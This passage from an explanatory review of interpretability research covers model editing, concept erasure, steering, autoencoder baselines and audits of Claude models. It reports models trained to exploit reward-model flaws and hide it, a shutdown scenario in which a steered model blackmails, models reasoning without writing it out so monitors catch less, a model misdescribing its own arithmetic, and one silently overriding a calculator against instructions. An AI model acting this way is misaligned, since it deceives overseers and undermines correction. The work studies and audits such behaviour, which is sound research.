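Editing took about four minutes with CrispEdit and more than seven hours with AlphaEdit. But when the prompt didn't present the question as part of a question-and-answer exercise, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer more often on two of the three datasets, in one case by 73.9% to 28.4%.

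The comparison with one-layer fine-tuning casts doubt on the idea that engineers should locate a fact before they edit it. That method uses no tracing, and its developers chose the layer by trying different ones. It matched AlphaEdit on new answers in this test and did far less harm, although it too did badly without the question-and-answer framing. CrispEdit doesn't locate individual facts either. It still follows the broadest lesson of causal tracing by editing only MLP weights, but its gains come from identifying what the edit should not change.

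### Erasing a concept

Sometimes an engineer wants to remove a whole subject, such as how to make a weapon, which would take a very long list of single edits. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use sparse autoencoders to find the relevant weights. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to its layer's output, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs can split up these vectors too. Their method, PISCES, has three steps:

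1. Find the features that raise or lower the probability of words connected with the concept, first automatically and then by hand.
2. Pick the neurons whose vectors contain these features strongly.
3. Set the features to a negative strength in those vectors, rebuild the vectors, and write them back into the model.

The researchers used PISCES to erase eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about the erased concept fell to 7.7% of its original level, while accuracy on similar subjects stayed at 87.6%. RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's activations on unwanted text, did almost as well, with 8.3% and 86.7%. PISCES had a clearer advantage on the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

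The larger difference appeared when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, after removing every passage that answered a test question. If a model could then answer those questions, much of the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

| Accuracy after relearning, as a share of the original | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
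| PISCES | 51.5% | 65.4% |
| RMU | 79.4% | 93.2% |
| MEMIT | 52.1% | 100.8% |

MEMIT did as well as PISCES on Gemma, but only after reducing the model's MMLU score to 57% of its original level. So editing selected features removed knowledge more thoroughly than fine-tuning did, but both models still recovered more than half of their original accuracy. An edit like this is therefore not a reliable way to keep dangerous knowledge from someone who can retrain the model.

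Across the eleven concepts on Gemma, remaining accuracy was lower when the features matched the concept better (a correlation of −0.72). The method worked well for golf and baseball, where the autoencoder had found clear features, and worse for uranium, where it hadn't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern after the erasures, but an engineer could inspect the features beforehand for some warning that an erasure was likely to fail. Eleven concepts are too few to say how reliable that warning would be.

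Some of the same researchers then asked where the remaining knowledge was. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected the embeddings, the numerical codes with which tokens enter the model, because earlier methods had edited only the MLP layers. When they also removed concept-related features from the codes of a few tokens, accuracy after relearning on Llama was 35%, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods. (These are raw scores, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the table.)

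They also included a good control. Editing the codes alone lowered Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept to 45.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was 76.9% when they added noise to the same codes instead, and 69.6% when they replaced them with an average code. The improvement therefore depended on what they removed, not just on which tokens they disturbed. In this case, a guess about where a model keeps its knowledge led to a better way of changing it, which Hase and colleagues had not found for single facts.

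### When steering goes backwards

Steering leaves the weights alone. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Because v is usually a difference between two averages, it may not suit every input.

Suppose an engineer wants more cautious answers from a model and has four questions, each with a cautious and an incautious answer. Subtracting the incautious answer's activation from the cautious answer's gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), which average to v = (1, 0). A simple measure of the effect of adding v is its dot product with each question's difference. By this measure, adding v moves the activation 3 units towards the cautious answer for the first two questions and 1 unit away from it for the other two. The average effect is +1, so the vector appears to work, but it makes half the answers less cautious.

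Daniel Tan and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They steered two chat models on multiple-choice questions about dozens of behaviours. The effect varied widely from one question to the next, and for some behaviours the vector pushed many answers the wrong way. Part of the apparent success came from irrelevant details, such as whether the wanted answer was option A or B. Vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but for several behaviours they didn't.

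Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with autoencoder features. Researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also report that strengthening features related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved a model's code on tasks that needed them.

Later work has made steering failures somewhat easier to anticipate. Joschka Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that steering is more effective when the differences between wanted and unwanted activations point in similar directions. In the example they point in different directions, which an engineer could see before steering the model. This helps the engineer decide whether to trust a vector, but it doesn't explain how the model produces the behaviour.

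### Predicting which feature will steer

Two autoencoder features with nearly the same description can have very different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "green" when asked for the colour of grass. Two features that seem to be about green activate on this prompt. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other does nothing.

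The researchers looked at which later features each of the two features connects to, giving a connection more weight if the features it joined tend to be active together on real text. The feature that affected the answer led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led to features for the numerical colour codes that web designers use. So the researchers asked for the code for green while suppressing this second feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

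This is a prediction in the strict sense. The researchers used the connections to work out where an apparently inactive feature should matter, and they were right. To see whether the approach works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely, and scored the position of the right one:

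(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| What Claude Opus 4.7 saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate each feature | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words each feature promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.4, compared with 2.8 for the texts alone and 3 for guessing. The connections helped, but Claude still usually couldn't identify the right feature. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. The poor score for the texts alone may matter more, since researchers usually name features from such texts. However, the groups were hard cases because the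 researchers had chosen features that looked alike.

The researchers also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and only that one made the model blackmail when they strengthened it. Like the colour code, this is a single case.

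### What came from the mechanism and what came from search

Most of these interventions combine a prediction about the model with a good deal of trial and error:

| Intervention | What an account of the model supplied | What search or tuning supplied |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | The type of layer, the token, and the formula for the weight change | The new value |
| AlphaEdit | Which weight changes leave the protected facts alone | The new value, and the cutoff for "unused" directions |
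| CrispEdit | Which weight changes barely affect the loss on ordinary text | The edit itself |
| PISCES | Which features and neurons to change | The threshold and strength, from 100 settings per concept |
| Embedding edits | The idea that token codes hold some of the remaining knowledge | The strength of the edit |
| Steering with an average vector | Very little | The vector, and usually the layer and strength |
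| Connection study | Where a feature should matter, with modest accuracy | The candidate features and their measured effects |

Engineers tune most of the machines they build, so search isn't a defect in itself, but tuning gives evidence only about the cases someone has tested. On six language tests, Fang and colleagues found no loss of general ability in Llama 3 after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. Ikram and colleagues made the same number of edits to a chat version of the model, and its score on school mathematics problems dropped from 73.5% to 45.5%.

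## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

Ikram and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with plain fine-tuning, the kind of test that Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, had called for in 2023. In a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, he argued that a tool for understanding networks is a means to an end, so researchers should judge it by whether it beats the alternatives at a job engineers need done.

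Casper named three such jobs: predicting how a network will handle new inputs, controlling it through well-chosen changes to its weights, and replacing it with a simpler program worked out from its internals. He thought the field had produced almost no competitive tools for any of them. Most of its successes were on toy tasks whose solutions a person could easily guess, whereas people use neural networks for problems nobody knows how to program directly.

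One of Casper's examples was work by Chris Olah's team, which explained neurons with synthetic images that activated them strongly and checked the explanations against real photographs that did the same. Casper asked why anyone needed the synthetic images. In a 2020 study, Judy Borowski and colleagues had already found that photographs helped people predict neurons' responses better than synthetic images did. A reader objected that a synthetic image can show which part of a photograph activates the neuron. Casper accepted this but still wanted to see the synthetic images tested on a task.

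He had no objection to exploratory work, as long as it didn't take up most of the field's effort. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate between researchers, took a similar view. This participant wanted people to try using the field's methods for something useful and compare the results with those of other methods. But they were happy to support methods that weren't competitive yet, as a government might support a young industry. That is reasonable as long as someone eventually makes the comparison.

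### How weak baselines flattered early results

A fair comparison gives the baseline the same labelled examples, budget and tuning effort as the new method. If an autoencoder feature catches 90% of harmful requests, that figure means little until someone compares it with the results from a probe, a keyword list, and a language model asked whether each request is harmful.

A common early score for autoencoders compared them with a broken model. Researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the model finish, and calculated

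loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2, the reconstruction raises it to 2.4, and setting the whole layer's activations to zero raises it to 12. The score is then 1 − 0.4/10, or 96%, but it is this high only because zeroing the layer raises the loss so much. The 0.4 increase from the reconstruction still lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a third.

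A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* noted that even GPT-2 achieves most of GPT-4's performance on a similar scale, so an explanation of GPT-4 could score very well while covering only what GPT-2 could already do. Another participant replied that the important differences between two models may lie in a few places, which researchers could explain without explaining the rest.

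In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq proposed a harsher measure, based on how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as a model with an autoencoder inserted. He estimated that for the best autoencoders of the time, this was usually 1–10% of the original training compute. The best case he knew of was a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, at 10%, a figure that *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) also cites. The range was partly a guess, because Bushnaq couldn't convert most published scores to this measure, and it describes only the autoencoders of 2024.

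*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* offers a partial remedy, fine-tuning the model slightly to work better with the autoencoder in place. According to IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, this reduces the drop in performance by 30–55%. In the example, the rise of 0.4 would shrink to between 0.18 and 0.28. The drawback is that researchers are then studying a slightly different model.

A comparison is also unfair if it credits a tool with information that anyone could have got by asking the model. *Pando* (2026) tests for this with models trained to explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. The baseline gets the same questions, answers and budget as the internal tools. When the models explained themselves truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. A tool's apparent success on such a model may therefore come from the model's answers.

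### Probing, detection and steering in 2025

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes trained on autoencoder features with probes trained on raw activations. They used 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They also tested the probes with few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. If the features correspond to meaningful concepts, they should help most under these conditions.

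With 113 datasets, some feature probes will beat ordinary methods by luck. So Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether having feature probes as an extra option improves results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with feature probes included. Including feature probes gave no consistent improvement on the test data. Simple probes also did about as well as feature probes when both could use every token of a text, a setting where features had seemed to have an advantage.

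In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team also tested kinds of requests that were absent from the training data, including jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on these. Single autoencoder features couldn't fit the training examples well. A probe that combined about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

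A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the information needed for the task, so choosing better features could not have fully fixed the problem. The team did find features useful for spotting faults in datasets. It had been moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later explained.

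*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, covers detection and steering on two sizes of Gemma 2. Its main test uses 500 concepts taken from descriptions of autoencoder features, which should have favoured autoencoders. For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept scored about 0.94, while autoencoder features scored about 0.70.

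For steering, a language model gave each answer marks from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, which punishes a low mark severely. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 0.5 gets

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/0.5) = 1

whereas the ordinary average would be 1.5. Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 0.9, the difference between averages about 0.24, and autoencoder features less than 0.2.

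These results became a standard criticism. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on verses that mock sparse autoencoders, cites them alongside the complaint that training an autoencoder is more art than science. But *AxBench* also shows that the descriptions caused part of the poor performance. When the researchers chose features using labelled examples instead of descriptions, the detection score rose above 0.9. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues reported that choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods that need labelled data.

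So the dictionaries contained more useful features than the first results suggested, but people couldn't find them by reading the labels. Anthropic's researchers later had the same problem with their features for "green". An engineer who needs labelled examples to choose a feature could also use the same examples to train a probe.

### Turning activations into text and back

Someone still has to work out what an autoencoder feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to remove this step by having a model describe its own activations. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study:

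1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of the numerical code for a token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns directly from the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

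The usual score compares the error with what one would get by always guessing the average activation:

variation explained = 1 − (error with descriptions / error with the average)

If the average gives an error of 0.5 and the descriptions give 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave scores of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised the scores to 0.6–0.8.

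The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two networks could have learned a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

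The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often right than isolated ones. But researchers can check accuracy only for claims about the text, which they can read themselves. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that nobody has the ground truth about the underlying computation.

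An intervention provides some evidence that the descriptions capture more than the text. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and usually ended it with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then switched to a mouse about half the time, sometimes in odd sentences.

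The method needs far more compute than a linear probe. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens of text, while a probe needs one multiplication and addition per dimension for each token. Anthropic therefore doesn't consider the method practical for large-scale monitoring during training.

### A benchmark of hidden misalignment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the method with other tools in an auditing game, where an AI agent investigates a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

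Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing test in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that a target model was exploiting flaws the target knew about. Listing odd behaviours wasn't enough to win. Auditors with natural language autoencoders won 12–15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Auditors without them won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

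This clearly improves on the baselines, although the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had also trained the tool on activations from a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model flaws. Versions trained on a later layer revealed individual quirks, but their output didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

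The marking scheme also involved some judgement. The researchers thought an older version gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to reward it. They checked the new scheme against their own marks for 22 reports before finalizing it for the main comparison.

When auditors could run ordinary text searches on the target's pretraining texts, which included the invented documents, they often found the answer almost at once, and the new tool gave no further benefit. Auditors with access to all the training data did worse because they tended to look in the wrong part of it, and the tool did help them. The tool therefore helped most when auditors didn't have the relevant data, which is a realistic situation for an outside auditor.

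Other benchmarks give mixed results. In *AuditBench* (2026), agents look for hidden behaviours in models that researchers trained in several ways. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models but made almost no difference for another. Even in the best case, they did worse than the best tools for questioning the model from outside.

Whether internal methods help also depends on the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with biases planted for clinical tasks. All three internal methods helped the auditor find biases about race, but steering reduced the recovery score by 0.21 for biases about age.

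### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for internal tools to find. For example, when researchers train a model to keep a word secret, that word can show up in the model's activations even though it never appears in the conversation, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted.

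They had an AI agent look for unexpected answers to mostly real user prompts and investigate each one by editing the prompt. In one case, the prompt included a program with a function randomNum(max, min), and Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names had caused the mistake.

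Each experiment of this kind provided a question with a known answer, such as "Would renaming the parameters change the behaviour?" A separate AI agent, the predictor, saw the original conversation and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult activations through a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

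None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues scored predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma by how often they gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. The tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across several settings for the number of tool calls and tokens, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The overall result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google and in tests on a smaller model.

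The predictors did use the tools, but the information was missing or misleading about as often as it helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the model's behaviour, but almost never connected them. A language model that checked the natural language autoencoder's output found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In the Gemma example, someone could know that the model represents both "max" and the wrong range without knowing that the name caused the mistake.

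Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because an intervention could come too close to running the experiment whose result was to be predicted. This ruled out activation patching, steering, and any circuit analysis that depends on them. The result is therefore evidence against three ways of reading activations, but leaves open whether a causal account of the same behaviour would have helped.

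Karvonen and colleagues also questioned the common claim that such tools are good at suggesting hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published four examples in which their tool suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour, including one from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Karvonen and colleagues gave two Claude models that predated the paper only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For all four behaviours, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. A person with a good chatbot might therefore have come up with the same hypotheses, although the tool could still help decide which to test first.

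### Using neurons without training a tool

Sparse and natural language autoencoders both need a lot of training, and probes need labelled examples. In the second of their November 2026 posts, Shone and Dunlap asked how useful a model's own neurons are, since these need neither. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activate them and the words they promote.

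These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So they are most useful for detecting a new kind of harmful text when no examples of it are available yet. For steering, adding a neuron's output vector worked about as well as methods that require training. That doesn't show that adding the vector would work better than a good prompt, the strongest method in *AxBench*.

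Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and found that fine-tuning often reuses functions that neurons already had. They used these comparisons to build methods that search the weights for the new behaviour without first finding an input that triggers it. These methods require a copy of the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

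Their results on unlearning are closer to an explanation. Engineers use unlearning methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and usually judge the result by how badly the model then answers questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In some cases the model appeared to have acquired a backdoor-like mechanism that detects the forbidden subject and disrupts the answer. A test that only counts wrong answers can't distinguish this from real forgetting. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had shown with PISCES that retraining the model can, but retraining doesn't show how the knowledge was hidden.

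### Whether losing to a baseline makes a field unscientific

Mechanistic interpretability can lose these comparisons and still be a science, because true knowledge of a mechanism is often not yet useful. Copernicus's tables predicted the positions of the planets hardly any better than Ptolemy's, although he was right that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nanda and colleagues were largely right about how a small network does modular addition, but their findings don't offer a practical way to add numbers.

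Some of the comparisons are still evidence against particular claims about mechanisms. If an autoencoder feature were Gemma's unit for representing harmful intent, it should separate harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as a probe does. No single feature did in DeepMind's test, so either the model has no single unit for harmful intent or the autoencoder missed it.

Losing to prompting at steering is much weaker evidence. A prompt affects the computation at every layer, while a steering vector usually changes the activations at only one, so prompting could win even if the vector were exactly the direction in which the model represents the concept.

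The result from Karvonen and colleagues matters more because predicting new cases tests an explanation itself, not just its usefulness to engineers. Supporters of circuits can reply that lists of active concepts were never meant to be complete explanations, but they then have to show that a causal account does better on the same kind of question.

Some of the simple methods that won also read the model's internal activations, including probes and the difference between averages that did best at detection in *AxBench*. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use probes as the first stage in detecting jailbreaks, because they use far less compute than having a language model check everything. Suppose a full check takes 100 units of compute per message, a probe takes 1, and the probe sends 5% of messages on to the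 full check. The average then falls from 100 units to 1 + 5 = 6.

The probe's practical success is evidence against critics who say that model internals are useless to engineers. But the probe doesn't explain how the model recognises a jailbreak or what it does with that information. It would be odd to count it as a success for mechanistic explanation, because researchers used it as the simple baseline that more ambitious tools failed to beat.

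### Tasks with no adequate behavioural baseline

Some questions can't be answered well from behaviour alone. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and the auditor wants to know whether it suspected a test without saying so. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, it might not realise it was being tested until asked, and a deceptive model might lie.

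Hidden triggers are another example. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase, behavioural testing will reveal the problem only if someone happens to try that phrase, and there are far too many phrases to try them all. An internal method might detect the mechanism without the phrase, though not all would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to state its own trigger, in which case a natural language autoencoder could miss it too.

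Reasoning that a model does not write out may be the most urgent case. Developers can currently often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, internal tools could become the better option even without improving, because reading the written reasoning would catch less misbehaviour.

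These same questions usually have no known answer against which to check the tools. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses internal tools on such questions in its published safety reports, and mostly hedges about how far to trust the results. They recommend practising on questions of the same form whose answers researchers can check, and regard failure there as a bad sign for the harder cases. For example, researchers can plant a hidden trigger and see whether an auditor finds it, but a planted trigger may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

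## Case reports from audits and investigations at AI laboratories

Researchers who plant a trigger in a model know what an auditor should find, but a company about to release a model has to explain behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic has published several attempts to explain such behaviour in its own Claude models. They resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient, proposes a cause and gives the evidence for it.

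### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, arrived at particular answers. They considered the model's own neurons too polysemantic to use, so they worked with a substitute:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to do the work of the model's MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLP layers will output instead of rebuilding its own input. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
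2. They put these features in place of the MLP neurons and run the result, the replacement model, on a single prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. Where the features get an activation wrong, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. They calculate how much each feature adds to each later one. This gives an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects as arrows.
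4. They remove the points and arrows that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppress or swap these groups in the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

The size of an arrow in the graph is the earlier feature's strength times the weight of its connection to the later one. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", so it contributes 2. If features for "capital" contribute another 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the graph explains 3.5 of the 4 units the "Austin" feature receives, and nobody can say what the 0.5 from the error node represents.

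Amodei's example of Dallas, Texas and Austin comes from this work. To test it, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effect, so they couldn't adjust the labels to suit the result.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers "36+59=" correctly. To find out how, Lindsey and colleagues first recorded which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each feature. The attribution graph for this sum then showed two parallel paths.

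One path approximates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

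When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its response described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two paths and no carrying. The model's account of its own arithmetic was therefore wrong, which is a reason not to rely on models' descriptions of themselves.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active on texts that contain no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. An explanation derived from plain arithmetic had correctly predicted the effect of an intervention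 on a very different text. The explanation doesn't cover how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They say that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the published examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

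The figure of a quarter measures how often the researchers were satisfied with a graph, and they could be satisfied with a graph that was wrong. Their interventions are better evidence but also have weaknesses. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output. Some of these changes required unnaturally strong interventions. To make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, they had to apply the synonym features at six times their usual strength. However, features taken from an English prompt also produced suitable synonyms in French and Chinese.

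In one case, the researchers went beyond single examples. They had found that Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before it starts the line, as in the poem about the carrot and the rabbit, and they saw features for the planned word in about half of the poems they studied. They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This success rate on a random sample is much more informative than another well-chosen poem would be.

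A known limitation of the method is that it can't show why a head attends where it does, because it copies the attention patterns. When Haiku finds the opposite of "small", one crucial step seems to work by changing where heads attend, so the graph omits it.

### The Jacobian lens

Graphs take a lot of manual work, and a researcher often just wants to know what a model is representing partway through its computation. One quick method is the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to the activation at a middle layer. That step normally turns the final layer's activation into a score for each token. The method works badly if the middle layers represent information differently from the final layer.

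The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the work through a comparison with the part of human brain activity that people have access to, such as an image that comes to mind. As *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* defines it, the lens multiplies the activation by a Jacobian before the model's last step:

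token scores = U × norm(Jh)

Here h is the activation, "norm" is the model's final rescaling, and U turns the result into a score for each token. The Jacobian J is a table of how much a small change in each number at the middle layer changes each number at the end. These values vary with the text, so researchers average them over many token positions.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the later layers swap them, and the last step then reads the first as "Texas" and the second as "Austin". If the activation at a middle layer is (0, 2), the logit lens reads "Austin". The J-lens applies the swap first, gets (2, 0), and reads "Texas".

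The method's weakness is that it averages over positions. If a direction raises the score for "Texas" by 1 at 90% of positions, but a noisy calculation gives −20 at the other 10%, the average effect is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and "Texas" disappears from the reading. In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described a remedy, the J++ lens, in Anthropic's research updates. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In the example, discarding the noisy 10% would restore the average effect to 1.

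The J++ lens also filters out tokens that look spurious. This would make readings look more sensible even if it made them no more accurate, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey also tested the lens on problems with intermediate steps, and it revealed those steps more reliably than the original J-lens did. They released their code, so other people can check the results on open models. Neel Nanda had already replicated some of the original J-lens findings on an open model. Anthropic published his commentary with those findings, along with outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

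A lens reading of "Texas", like a successful probe, doesn't show what the model does with that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a lens outputs only scores for tokens, whereas their natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences. Anthropic used those sentences when it audited Claude Opus 4.6.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Text descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model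 answered in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is the best-supported case from the audit, because the evidence came from outside the model. But anyone who saw a model answer in Russian might have searched the training data for Russian answers, even without a description of its activations.

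In another case, which concerned honesty, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model had instructions to report the calculator's results accurately, but it reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the calculator's.

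The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. This inference is the part of the account that matters most for safety, but the graph doesn't test it. It depends on exactly where the descriptions mention deception, and they often contain invented details.

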